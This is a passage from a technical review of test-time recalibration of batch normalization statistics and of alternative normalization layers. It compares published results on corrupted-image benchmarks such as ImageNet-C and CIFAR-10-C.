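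$$(\mathrm{E}\,m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(m)+(\mathrm{E}\,s)^2+\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

BN fixes the total at 1 and the first part at 0, and training can divide the rest as the task requires. IN sets m = 0 and s = 1 for every image, so the variances of m and s between images are both zero. The scale and shift parameters cannot restore this variation, because they give every image the same mean β and standard deviation γ.

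In a network with instance normalization (IN), a channel cannot signal whether something is present in the picture by how strongly it responds overall. Suppose a channel responds to wheels. On a photograph of a car, its values at four positions are 0, 0, 0 and 8. On a photograph of a lake, they are 0, 0, 0 and 0.08. IN turns both into −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Recalibrated BN would subtract the same mean and divide by the same standard deviation for both photographs, so the response to the car would remain much larger than the response to the lake. The theoretical case for recalibrated BN over IN is that it removes what all the images have in common and keeps the differences between them.

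Labatie and colleagues expect the loss to matter most in deep layers, where channels respond to objects. They suggest that IN suits style transfer because it acts on low-level features there.

Whole-image LN has the opposite weakness. In deep layers the first of the four parts takes over, so each channel becomes nearly constant across images and positions. A rectifier then passes almost everything in a channel or almost nothing, and the layer adds little. For wide networks with random weights, Labatie and colleagues prove that the share of the other three parts at layer l is at most about

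$$\left(\frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+\beta^2}\right)^{l-1}$$

where γ and β are the typical sizes of the scale and shift parameters. With γ = 1 and β = 0.2, less than half is left by layer 20. Their proof covers random networks only, but they also measured the effect in ResNet-50 throughout training on ImageNet. GN has both weaknesses in milder form.

Proxy Normalization adds a step after the rectifier that normalizes each channel with an estimated mean and variance. The estimates come from passing a Gaussian proxy variable through the same scale, shift and rectifier. On clean ImageNet images, this raised the accuracy of a GN ResNet-50 with eight groups from 75.4% to 76.3%, matching BN. The estimates depend only on learned parameters, so they do not adjust when corruption shifts the activation statistics.

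### Mixing stored and test statistics

So far the test statistics have been exact. With only a few test images they are noisy, and Schneider and colleagues therefore mix them with the frozen statistics. If n is the number of test images and N the prior weight, the frozen statistics get the weight w = N/(N + n) and the test statistics get the remaining n/(N + n):

$$\bar\mu=w\,\mu_s+(1-w)\,\hat\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=w\,\sigma_s^2+(1-w)\,\hat\sigma_t^2$$

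where s marks the stored training values and the hats mark estimates from the test batch. N = 0 discards the frozen statistics, and a very large N ignores the test images. With N = 8, n = 8 and perfect estimates, the example channel gets a mean of 2 and a variance of 6.5. Its normalized output then has mean 0.39 and standard deviation 1.18, against 1 and 1.5 with frozen statistics.

A larger N reduces noise but leaves more of the mismatch in place. Their Proposition 1 puts bounds on the total harm, which they measure as the expected squared Wasserstein distance between the mixed statistics and the true test statistics. The lower bound is

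$$L=\left(\sigma_t-\sqrt{\frac{N\sigma_s^2+(n-1)\sigma_t^2}{N+n}}\right)^2+\frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}{(N+n)^2}+\frac{n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}$$

The leftmost term is the error in scale. It contains n − 1 because the variance of a small sample is, on average, slightly too low. The middle term is the bias from keeping part of the stored mean. The last term is the noise in the batch mean, whose variance is σₜ²/n before mixing.

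The upper bound adds a term for noise in the estimated standard deviation. That term can be large for small batches, so the table below also gives the expected distance, computed numerically from the same model. The table uses n = 8 and sets both variances to 1.

| Prior weight N | L, mean shift 1 | Expected distance, shift 1 | L, mean shift 0.25 | Expected distance, shift 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
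| 0 | 0.129 | 0.195 | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.163 | 0.103 | 0.152 |
| 8 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.048 | 0.062 |
| 16 | 0.459 | 0.465 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| Frozen statistics | 1 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

When the mean has shifted by one standard deviation, almost any use of the test images beats frozen statistics, and a small N is best. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, recalibrating on eight images with N = 0 is about three times worse than keeping the frozen statistics. With N = 8, the expected distance for this smaller shift is practically the same as with frozen statistics, although the lower bound suggests a clear gain. A gain in expected distance appears only with a larger N.

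Schneider and colleagues assume that the n activations are independent draws from a normal distribution and that error rises linearly with the Wasserstein distance. They treat each channel separately and ignore the structure of the network. Counting each image as one draw is also a simplification, because an early layer has thousands of positions per image, which together carry more information than a single draw even though neighboring positions are strongly correlated.

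### The best weight, and skewed activations

Kimura (2025), in *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics*, looks for the best mixture directly. He considers only the mean and chooses the weight λ on the stored mean that minimizes an expected squared error. With M training activations, n test activations and a shift of Δ between the true means, his answer is

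$$\lambda^*=\frac{\dfrac{\sigma_t^2}{n}-\dfrac12\left(\dfrac{\kappa_s}{M^{3/2}}+\dfrac{\kappa_t}{n^{3/2}}\right)}{\Delta^2+\dfrac{\sigma_s^2}{M}+\dfrac{\sigma_t^2}{n}}$$

Here κ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive for one with a long right tail. If both κ are zero and M is very large, the formula reduces to the mixing rule with

$$N=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\Delta^2}$$

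A shift of 1 gives N = 1 and a shift of 0.25 gives N = 16, which match the best rows in the table. N does not depend on the batch size.

Measured results only partly agree with the theory. For a ResNet-50 and batches of eight, Schneider and colleagues recorded an mCE of 71.6 at N = 1, 65.0 at N = 32 and 72.0 at N = 256, so the trade-off is real and an intermediate N works best. But the best N on their grid grew with batch size, from 16 for a single image to 128 for 64 images, which does not fit a constant N. The choice of N matters less for large batches, and they recommend values from 8 to 128 when n is below 32.

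The skewness terms in Kimura's formula are new, and there are good reasons to doubt them. He uses an Edgeworth expansion, a standard correction to the normal approximation, to describe how skewness affects the distribution of the gap between batch mean and training mean. That step is sound for independent activations with finite higher moments. He then adds a skewness term to the squared error, but the expected squared error of a weighted average of two independent means depends only on their biases and variances. The units do not match either. Variance scales with the square of the activations and κ with the cube, so multiplying all activations by ten would change the recommended weight.

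The formula also needs a sign condition, because Kimura removes an absolute value to solve for λ. In one remark, he says the weight on the stored mean rises with the number of test samples, but without skewness the formula makes it fall. He ran no experiments. His bound limits how much higher the adapted network's risk can be than the frozen network's, but does not establish that adaptation helps. The simple form of N is useful, but the higher-order part gives no reliable guidance yet.

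### Statistics as a path between positions

All of these models treat a mean or variance as a nuisance quantity to estimate accurately. Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Spooky Action at a Distance* that networks can also learn to send information through these statistics.

They trained a one-dimensional convolutional network to take 600 random numbers as input and output each position's location in the sequence. The network had 32 layers and could combine inputs up to 64 steps away on either side. Without normalization, it succeeded only near the ends, where the zero padding reveals the location, and output the average position everywhere else. With IN, it succeeded along the whole sequence.

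Their explanation is that two nearby positions process overlapping stretches of the input. The network can raise or lower the shared mean and standard deviation based on one stretch, and a position whose stretch contains some of the same numbers can use the change. Repeating this over several layers carries the information further. To test this, they fed two sequences through copies of a network connected only by the normalization statistics. The network could tell the sequences apart once they shared about half their numbers.

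GN also allowed this, and more groups worked better. BN did too, in a test with batches of four and sequences of length 250, but only when the network used batch statistics rather than frozen statistics at test time. A transformer's LN does not allow it, because it does not average over positions.

Pfrommer and colleagues present this as a rival explanation for why networks trained with BN on small batches do badly when they switch to frozen statistics. The usual explanation is that statistics from tiny batches fluctuate and differ from the stored ones. Wu and Johnson give this explanation, as does *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020), which compares the unstable statistics of batches of two with the much steadier ones of batches of 32. Wu and Johnson's main evidence is that using batch statistics at test time recovers most of the lost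 accuracy. This fits both explanations, because it restores the kind of statistics used in training and also reopens the path between positions.

Pfrommer and colleagues used random numbers and a task that rewards communication, so their experiments show that the mechanism is possible, but not that image classifiers rely on it. The mechanism also cannot explain why recalibration on a large test set helps. When Schneider and colleagues computed the statistics from all 50,000 corrupted images, no single image could noticeably change them, so images could not communicate through them, just as they cannot through frozen statistics. The mCE of their ResNet-50 still fell from 76.7 to 62.2.

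## Experiments that replace the stored statistics at test time

Recalibration came to the corruption benchmarks from domain adaptation, the study of how to adapt a model trained on one kind of data to another kind that has no labels. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* introduced it there in 2016 as AdaBN (adaptive batch normalization). Nado and colleagues describe AdaBN as the only earlier normalization method in that field that did not change training, but it needed the whole test set, or a moving average over it. In 2020 three groups tested the idea on ImageNet-C and found that a few dozen images give most of the benefit.

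### The procedure

1. Train a network with BN in the usual way. Its weights and its scale and shift parameters stay as they are from here on.
2. Gather unlabelled test images that share a corruption, in random order.
3. Pass them through the network. At each BN layer, compute every channel's mean and variance over these images and all positions. With few images, mix the results with the frozen statistics, using a prior weight N.
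4. Normalize with the new statistics before going on, so that the next layer measures activations that the earlier layers have already corrected.
5. Read off the predictions, either for the same images or for later ones with the same corruption.

Replacing the stored statistics takes a few lines of code in PyTorch. Schneider and colleagues switch the BN layers to training mode and leave the rest of the network in evaluation mode. They warn users to shuffle the test images, because the statistics of a batch sorted by class partly reflect the class. In a ResNet-50, the procedure replaces about 53,000 stored numbers, a mean and a variance for each channel, and leaves the 25.6 million trained parameters unchanged.

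### Results on the corruption benchmarks

The table below gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the gain from recalibration divided by the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy with frozen statistics. Benz and colleagues took their ResNet-50 from the same public library as Schneider and colleagues, so the table uses the same clean accuracy for both.

| Study | Network and test set | Images per estimate | Clean | Frozen | Recalibrated | Share of gap recovered |
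|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 50,000 | 76.1 | 39.2 | 50.7 | 31% |
| Schneider and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 8, mixed with frozen | 76.1 | 39.2 | 48.6 | 25% |
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 32 | 76.1 | 39.2 | 48.7 | 26% |
| Burns and Steinhardt | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | Full test set | 76.1 | 38.1 | 46.9 | 23% |
| Burns and Steinhardt | WideResNet, TinyImageNet-C | Full test set | 63.8 | 24.7 | 40.1 | 39% |
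| Burns and Steinhardt | WideResNet, CIFAR-10-C | Full test set | 94.8 | 72.3 | 83.6 | 50% |

On ImageNet-C, recalibration recovers between a quarter and a third of the accuracy lost to corruption. In the best case, the ResNet-50 is still 25 points below its clean accuracy. Recalibration recovers a larger share on the smaller images of CIFAR-10-C and TinyImageNet-C.

Burns and Steinhardt report a gain almost three points smaller than Schneider and colleagues do, although both used the same released network and benchmark. Neither paper explains the difference, so differences of a few points between papers should not count for much, including the one between Schneider and colleagues' mCE of 62.2 and Nado and colleagues' 60.28. Nado and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 and recalibrated it on batches of 100 images. To their knowledge, their score was the best at the time for a network trained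 without additional data augmentation.

Networks other than the ResNet-50 also gain. Schneider and colleagues recalibrated 25 ImageNet networks on 2,000 images at a time, and mCE improved in every architecture family, typically by about ten points. Of the six ImageNet networks that Benz and colleagues tested, VGG-19 gained the most accuracy (10.1 points) and a Wide ResNet-101 the least (5.4). On CIFAR-10-C, their eight networks gained between 4.8 and 10.9 points. The known exceptions are networks pretrained on very large datasets.

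Networks already trained for robustness gain as well. Schneider and colleagues give these mCEs for the ResNet-50, and for the larger ResNeXt-101 in the last row:

| Training | Frozen | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| Stylized images | 69.3 | 59.5 |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4 | 53.6 |
| Adversarial noise and stylized images | 60.7 | 53.6 |
| AugMix (mixtures of altered copies of each image) | 65.3 | 51.0 |
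| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 49.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, ResNeXt-101 | 44.5 | 38.0 |

Recalibration lowers the mCE of these training methods by 6.5 to 14.3 points. It would add little if they worked only by making a network tolerate shifted statistics, so they must do something else too. Recalibration also changes the ranking, since AugMix is worse than adversarial noise training with frozen statistics but better with recalibrated ones. Adding stylized images to adversarial noise training lowers the frozen mCE by 2.7 points but does not lower the recalibrated mCE, which suggests that the stylized images were helping with the same mismatch that recalibration removes.

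Benz and colleagues found a larger gain in ResNet-50s trained on adversarial examples. Recalibration raised one network's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 31.1%, which was below the ordinary network's, to 46.9%, which was close to the ordinary network's. Recalibrating on adversarial examples made networks less accurate on those examples, so the method does not protect against deliberate attacks.

### Gains by type of corruption

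Schneider and colleagues' appendix gives the ResNet-50's average error for each corruption family before and after recalibration on the full set. The last two columns use the model's clean error of 23.9%.

| Family | Frozen error | Recalibrated error | Gain (points) | Share of gap recovered | Points still above clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3% | 58.4% | 14.9 | 30% | 34.5 |
| Blur | 64.9% | 55.7% | 9.2 | 22% | 31.8 |
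| Weather | 53.9% | 43.8% | 10.0 | 33% | 19.9 |
| Digital | 54.4% | 41.5% | 12.8 | 42% | 17.6 |

Accuracy rises most under noise, but it had also fallen most, and the share of the loss recovered is only average. This would be expected if noise both shifts the mean and variance a lot and obscures the signal, since recalibration corrects only the shift. The share recovered is largest for digital corruptions. Blur has the smallest gain and the smallest share recovered, but results vary widely among the blurs. The four standard blurs gain 9.2 points between them, while the extra Gaussian blur gains less than one.

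For the ResNet-50, error fell on all 15 corruptions. A small network can lose on some of them. Benz and colleagues recalibrated a ResNet-20 on 32 images from CIFAR-10-C at severity 3, and compared it with copies of the network trained on each corruption directly. Their accuracies, in percent, include these:

| Corruption | Frozen | Recalibrated | Trained on this corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 |
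| Glass blur | 51.2 | 62.5 | 87.6 |
| Motion blur | 65.9 | 75.6 | 90.4 |
| Contrast | 80.6 | 80.6 | 91.6 |
| Snow | 76.7 | 70.4 | 90.0 |
| JPEG compression | 76.1 | 68.8 | 86.4 |
| Brightness | 90.4 | 82.6 | 91.6 |

The last column is a fairer upper limit than clean accuracy, because a corruption can destroy information that no method could recover. For Gaussian noise, this limit is still 25 points above the recalibrated network's accuracy. The noisy images contain enough information for a network with different weights to identify most objects.

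In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, correcting the mean and variance of features on 50,000 images recovered 31% of the gap on ImageNet-C. This does not support their conclusion that differences in these statistics can explain most of the loss on corrupted images. The ResNet-20 results suggest that much of the remaining gap depends on the weights. Their weaker conclusion, that useful features survive in the corrupted images, is sound because accuracy rises without any retraining.

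### The cost of recalibrating

Brightness hardly harmed the ResNet-20, yet recalibration lowered its accuracy on that corruption by eight points. Recalibration evidently reduces accuracy by itself, which shows when there is little mismatch to correct. Burns and Steinhardt measured this loss on clean test images, where accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10, from 63.8% to 60.3% on TinyImageNet and from 76.1% to 75.6% on ImageNet.

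Burns and Steinhardt traced much of the accuracy loss to data augmentation. Their CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks were trained on randomly shifted images with black padding along the edges, and the stored statistics include that padding. Test images have no padding, so recalibrating on them shifts all the other activations to compensate for its absence. When Burns and Steinhardt computed the statistics on test images with the training augmentation applied, and then classified the unaugmented images, the loss on clean CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet disappeared. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 83.6% to 86.7%, closing 64% of the gap. On ImageNet-C the same change lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 43.3%, so it is worth trying but is not a safe default.

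Errors in the estimated means may also contribute. Correcting only the variances in Benz and colleagues' ResNet-20 gave an average accuracy of 79.3% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 73.0% for correcting both statistics, 69.3% for only the means and 68.2% for neither. A deeper ResNet-56 did about equally well whether only the variances or both statistics were corrected.

ImageNet-C gave the opposite result. The ResNet-50 needed both corrections to reach 48.7%. Correcting only the means gave 37.2% and correcting only the variances gave 34.2%, both worse than the frozen network's 39.2%. In the single-channel example, either correction alone brings the output closer to its clean distribution. In a deep network, however, each half-corrected layer passes its output to the next, and the result can be worse than with no correction.

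### How many images it takes

Schneider and colleagues tried many combinations of batch size and prior weight on the ResNet-50. These are some of the resulting mCEs, to compare with 76.7 for frozen statistics:

| Test images | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 2 | 98.1 | 69.6 | 74.2 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 16 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
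| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

Mixing in statistics from a single test image can lower the mCE. With N = 16, the frozen statistics make up 16/17 of the mixture and the image's own statistics 1/17, and the mCE falls by 5.3 points, over a third of the reduction achieved with the full test set. Each image is classified independently of the others, so this meets the benchmark's standard protocol. With N = 1, the two sources count equally, and the network does worse than AlexNet. Networks trained for robustness gain less from one image. The mCE of the AugMix network, for instance, fell from 65.3 to 61.8 at its best N.

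When the frozen statistics were not used at all, the ResNet-50 needed about eight test images to do better than it had with them, and improvement slowed after 16 to 32. CIFAR-10 networks need fewer. With Gaussian noise, Benz and colleagues saw a clear gain in a ResNet-18 from two images, and little more beyond 32. Nado and colleagues, who used larger batches, found that gains levelled off at around 100 images on CIFAR-10-C and 100 to 250 on ImageNet-C.

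At the bottom of the table, an equal mixture of frozen statistics and statistics from 128 test images gives an mCE of 61.6, slightly better than the 62.2 from the statistics of all 50,000 images alone. Estimation noise cannot explain the higher error with 50,000 images, because statistics from that many images have almost none. The true test statistics are therefore not quite the best ones to normalize with, although they are the target in the theory behind the prior weight.

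Nado and colleagues also tested whether a network needs statistics from the batch it is classifying. For each corruption and severity, they stored the statistics of the first 500 images and reused them for all later batches. Performance fell only marginally. The statistics therefore need to come from the right corruption but not from the current batch, so a user can collect them once and then classify each image independently. Schneider and colleagues report that a running average over the test images also comes close to the full-set result, even when images arrive one at a time.

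Recalibrating fewer BN layers works less well than recalibrating with fewer images. Nado and colleagues' network did worse with only its last BN layer recalibrated than with none.

### Confidence

A frozen network tends to make wrong predictions with high confidence on corrupted images. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. If a network's mean confidence in a bin is 90% and its accuracy is 70%, the difference for that bin is 20 percentage points.

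Recalibration roughly halved this error in Burns and Steinhardt's tests, from 21.5% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10-C, from 25.0% to 15.2% on TinyImageNet-C and from 12.0% to 5.2% on ImageNet-C. Nado and colleagues found that recalibration worked better under corruption than temperature scaling, which divides a network's final scores by a constant tuned on clean images. On ImageNet-C, averaging the predictions of an ensemble of ten recalibrated networks gave the best accuracy and the best Brier score of the methods they tried.

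Recalibration can improve a network's calibration while lowering its accuracy. On the ordinary photographs of ImageNetV2, it lowered the accuracy of Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 from 62.0% to 58.3% but also reduced its calibration error from 8.5% to 6.5%. Recalibrated networks are generally less confident, which improves the calibration of an overconfident network even if its accuracy does not improve.

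### Other kinds of shift

Results on other ImageNet test sets vary considerably. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50, except in the ImageNet-A row, which is for a DenseNet-121.

| Test set | Contents | Frozen | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Artistic renditions of 200 classes | 36.2% | 40.1% |
| Stylized ImageNet | Photographs with altered texture and style | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| ObjectNet | Objects from unusual viewpoints on new backgrounds | 21.8% | 24.0% |
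| ImageNetV2 | New photographs chosen to resemble ImageNet's | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs selected because networks fail on them | 1.80% | 1.87% |

The figures for ImageNet-R and ObjectNet come from Schneider and colleagues, those for Stylized ImageNet and ImageNetV2 from Burns and Steinhardt, and those for ImageNet-A from Nado and colleagues.

Outside the corruption benchmarks, recalibration helps most clearly on ImageNet-R. Seven other networks trained for robustness also improved on it, by 1.8 to 5.3 points, although the standard ResNet-50 needed more than 32 images to benefit. Burns and Steinhardt count Stylized ImageNet as a success too, because accuracy rose by 43% of its starting value, compared with 23% on ImageNet-C. That relative gain looks large because the starting accuracy was low. Recalibration recovered 3.1 of the 69 points lost to stylization, less than 5%,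 so the mean and variance of each channel are a small part of the problem even when only the style changes.

On ImageNetV2, the stored statistics need no correction. Schneider and colleagues found that as the batch grew, accuracy approached that of the network with frozen statistics, as it did on ImageNet's own validation images. When Burns and Steinhardt applied the training augmentation while computing the new statistics, accuracy was 63.8%, slightly above the 63.2% with frozen statistics. Most of the apparent harm from replacing the statistics therefore comes from the recalibration itself rather than from the photographs.

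On ObjectNet, the shift differs from image to image because viewpoints and backgrounds vary, so one set of statistics cannot fit every image. Schneider and colleagues saw slight gains with large batches. To test their explanation, they shuffled the ImageNet-C corruptions together, which removed nearly all of the benefit of replacing the statistics there as well. On ImageNet-A, the problem seems instead to be that the networks rely on the wrong features. Replacing the statistics hardly changed the error rate of their ResNet-50, which was above 99%.

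### Training the scale and shift parameters as well

Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2021, goes one step further than recalibration. It normalizes each test batch with that batch's own statistics, then adjusts the scale and shift parameters by gradient descent to make the predictions more decisive. It measures indecision by entropy,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. A prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and one split 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.06. No labels enter the calculation. The danger is that a network can lower its entropy by becoming sure of wrong answers, or by giving every image the same label.

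Recalibration and Tent's training act on the same part of the network. Replacing the stored μₛ and σₛ with the test values μₜ and σₜ has exactly the same effect as keeping the stored ones and changing the scale and shift to

$$\gamma'=\gamma\,\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t},\qquad \beta'=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mu_s-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

For the example channel with γ = 1 and β = 0, the new values are 2/3 and −2/3. Gradient descent could in principle find these values, but recalibration computes them in one pass, and training can then improve on them.

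Dip and Etemad (2026), in *SPeaR*, provide a recent comparison at the highest severity. Their own method, SPeaR, leaves the pretrained network as it is and inserts a few additional scale-and-shift modules between its stages. The modules begin by doing nothing. SPeaR trains them on the test stream to lower entropy, but only while the network is unsure, with one penalty for favoring a few classes and another for straying far from the starting point. The error rates, in percent, are:

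| Test set | Batch size | Frozen | Tent | SPeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 4 | 43.1 | 58.3 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 16 | 43.1 | 24.3 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 256 | 43.1 | 19.5 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 4 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 65.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 16 | 81.8 | 63.5 | 60.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 256 | 81.8 | 61.2 | 54.8 |

The frozen figure for ImageNet-C is the average of the paper's results for individual corruptions; its summary table prints 80.8.

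With large batches, Tent removes more than half of the frozen network's errors on CIFAR-10-C and a quarter of them on ImageNet-C. The comparison does not include recalibration alone, so it does not show how much of Tent's gain comes from new statistics and how much from training. In an ablation of SPeaR on CIFAR-10-C, lowering entropy without mixing statistics or applying either penalty raised the error from the frozen network's 43.1% to 61.6%. The runs without mixing appear to have used frozen statistics, since the error was 43.1% when only the penalty for straying was on. Tent, by contrast, lowers entropy with new statistics and reduces the error. The two methods train different parameters, so this is not a controlled test, but it suggests that recalibration supplies a large part of Tent's gain and perhaps makes the rest possible.

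The penalties can partly replace new statistics. With both penalties on and the statistics still frozen, SPeaR's error was 24.0%, and mixing in the test statistics lowered it to 20.6%. On CIFAR-100-C, the corresponding errors were 40.8% and 34.2%, down from 46.5% with frozen statistics and neither penalty. This overlap is expected because changing the scale and shift can have a similar effect to recalibration. The improvement attributed to each part therefore depends on which is added first.

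Dip and Etemad also looked for the best mixture of frozen and test statistics. They gave the test statistics a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with batches of 4, 16, 64 and 256 images. An equal mixture had the lowest error at every batch size, on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

Schneider and colleagues' ImageNet-C results agree with this only for large batches. With 64 images, an equal mixture gives an mCE of 62.0, and the best mixture they list gives 61.7. With four images, an equal mixture gives 74.7, whereas N = 16, which gives the test statistics a weight of only 0.2, lowers the mCE to 67.5. The disagreement on small batches could be because SPeaR's trained modules can correct some of the error that a poor mixture leaves, or because Dip and Etemad tested only the highest severity, where the frozen statistics are least accurate and should get less weight. For plain recalibration on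 small batches, the older advice to rely mainly on the frozen statistics still holds.

Methods that train on the test stream can also become less accurate over time. Maharana and colleagues name two risks when conditions keep changing: the network may forget what it learned in training, and early mistakes may cause later ones. Dip and Etemad ran several methods through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C in sequence, without resetting them or retuning their settings for the longer run. The error of one method, Continual Momentum Filtering, rose from 39.0% on Gaussian noise, the first corruption, to 97.9% on JPEG compression, the last. Batch-by-batch recalibration cannot drift this way, because it never changes the weights and it discards each batch's statistics when the next batch arrives.

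## Training the same network with different normalization layers

Recalibration adjusts a network after training, and it works best with many test images that share a corruption. Another option is to train the network without stored averages, using GN, LN, IN or no normalization layers. The fairest test is to train one architecture several times, changing only the normalization layer, and compare the results on corrupted images.

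In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) removed BN from a WideResNet and from VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers. Deep residual networks like the WideResNet are hard to train without normalization, so for that network the team used Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights that makes such training possible. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNets with Fixup and with GN. Burns and Steinhardt compared BN with GN and IN in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, as did Benz and colleagues in their own work.

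The table gives percent accuracy on corrupted images, with clean accuracy in brackets where the study reports it. For corrupted images, Galloway and colleagues report only the average difference from frozen BN.

| Study | Network | Test set | Frozen BN | No normalization | GN | IN | Recalibrated BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galloway and colleagues | VGG8 | CIFAR-10-C | baseline (88.7) | +1.9 (87.9) | | | |
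| Galloway and colleagues | VGG13 | CIFAR-10-C | baseline (93.0) | +2.0 (91.7) | | | |
| Galloway and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10-C | baseline (95.9) | +1.6 (94.6), Fixup | | | |
| Burns and Steinhardt | WideResNet-40-2 | CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 (94.8) | | 81.7 (93.9) | 81.4 (93.5) | 83.6 (92.8) |
| Burns and Steinhardt | WideResNet-40-2 | TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 (63.8) | | 22.9 (58.1) | 17.0 (45.3) | 40.1 (60.3) |
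| Benz and colleagues | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10-C | 73.9 | | 80.5 | 81.2 | 84.3 |
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10-C | 74.0 | | 82.4 | 83.2 | 83.1 |
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet-18 | ImageNet-C | 32.9 | | 35.1 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Benz and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 39.2 (76.1) | | 43.6 | 34.4 | 48.7 |
| Schneider and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 39.2 (76.1) | 43.2 (75.8), Fixup | 42.7 | | 50.7 |

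Burns and Steinhardt's GN figures are for 16 groups. Schneider and colleagues measured the accuracy of GN and Fixup on a shuffled sample of ImageNet-C, on which their frozen BN network reached 38.9% accuracy.

Frozen BN usually has the lowest accuracy, but GN and IN both do worse on TinyImageNet-C, and IN does worse on ImageNet-C. The advantage of replacing BN ranges from less than two points to more than nine. Recalibrated BN has the highest accuracy wherever it is reported, except for a near tie with IN in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. Burns and Steinhardt write in a caption that GN and IN do worse than BN under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10-C, this is true only of recalibrated BN, since frozen BN is about nine points less accurate than both.

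### What happens when normalization is removed

Galloway and colleagues found small differences on average but very large ones on noise. With Gaussian noise, VGG13 classified 64.5% of the images correctly without BN and 43.6% with it. The table shows by how many percentage points BN lowered accuracy on each type of noise. A negative number means BN raised accuracy. The last column is calculated from the published averages, with an uncertainty of about a point for VGG8 and half a point for the other two.

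| Network | Gaussian | Impulse | Shot | Speckle | Average of the other 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| VGG13 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 14.1 | 11.1 | −1.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 8.7 | 6.9 | −0.5 |

The networks with BN made more mistakes on every type of noise at every severity. For VGG13, the gap on Gaussian noise reached 26 to 28 points at the three highest severities. On the other corruptions, BN made almost no difference on average and probably helped VGG13 a little. The overall result therefore depends heavily on the share of noise among the corruptions. Noise makes up four of the 19 types here. If it made up half, VGG13 would do about seven points worse with BN, instead of two.

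BN's effect on some corruptions also depends on the network. In the WideResNet, BN raised accuracy by 4.9 points on contrast, 2.8 on snow and 2.3 on spatter, but lowered it by 4.6 on JPEG compression. In VGG8, it lowered accuracy on contrast by 4.4 points. Galloway and colleagues suggest that contrast, snow and spatter leave texture intact while noise destroys it everywhere, and that BN makes networks rely more on texture. They judged this by eye and did not measure it.

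In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) found a similar pattern in VGG16, which was more robust to noise without normalization but more robust to fog and contrast with it. IN did especially well on contrast, as expected, since it removes each image's own contrast.

In Galloway and colleagues' experiment, VGG13 trained with a learning rate ten times higher when it had BN, so BN was not the only difference between the two versions. The learning rate is probably not the main cause of the accuracy gap, though. In a separate test with added Gaussian noise, BN lowered VGG8's accuracy by about six points when both versions used the same learning rate and by about five when they did not.

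The other concern is random variation between training runs. Across five trained copies of the WideResNet with BN, the standard error of the average accuracy on noise was about 2.3 points, which implies that individual copies typically differed from the average by about five points. A study that trains only one network with each type of normalization layer could easily find a difference of several points on noise by chance.

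BN does not reduce accuracy on noise in every dataset. Hendrycks and Dietterich's VGG-19 did better with BN on all 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, including noise. BN raised clean accuracy by 1.8 points in that network and by 1.3 in Galloway and colleagues' VGG13, so the difference in clean accuracy gains is unlikely to explain why BN helped on noise in one network and hurt in the other.

### Group normalization and Fixup on ImageNet-C

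Schneider and colleagues trained three sizes of ResNet with GN and with Fixup, and compared them with BN networks from a public library. These are the mCEs:

| Version | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BN | 76.7 | 69.0 | 69.3 |
| Fixup | 72.0 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| GN | 72.4 | 67.6 | 65.4 |
| Recalibrated BN | 62.2 | 59.1 | 58.0 |

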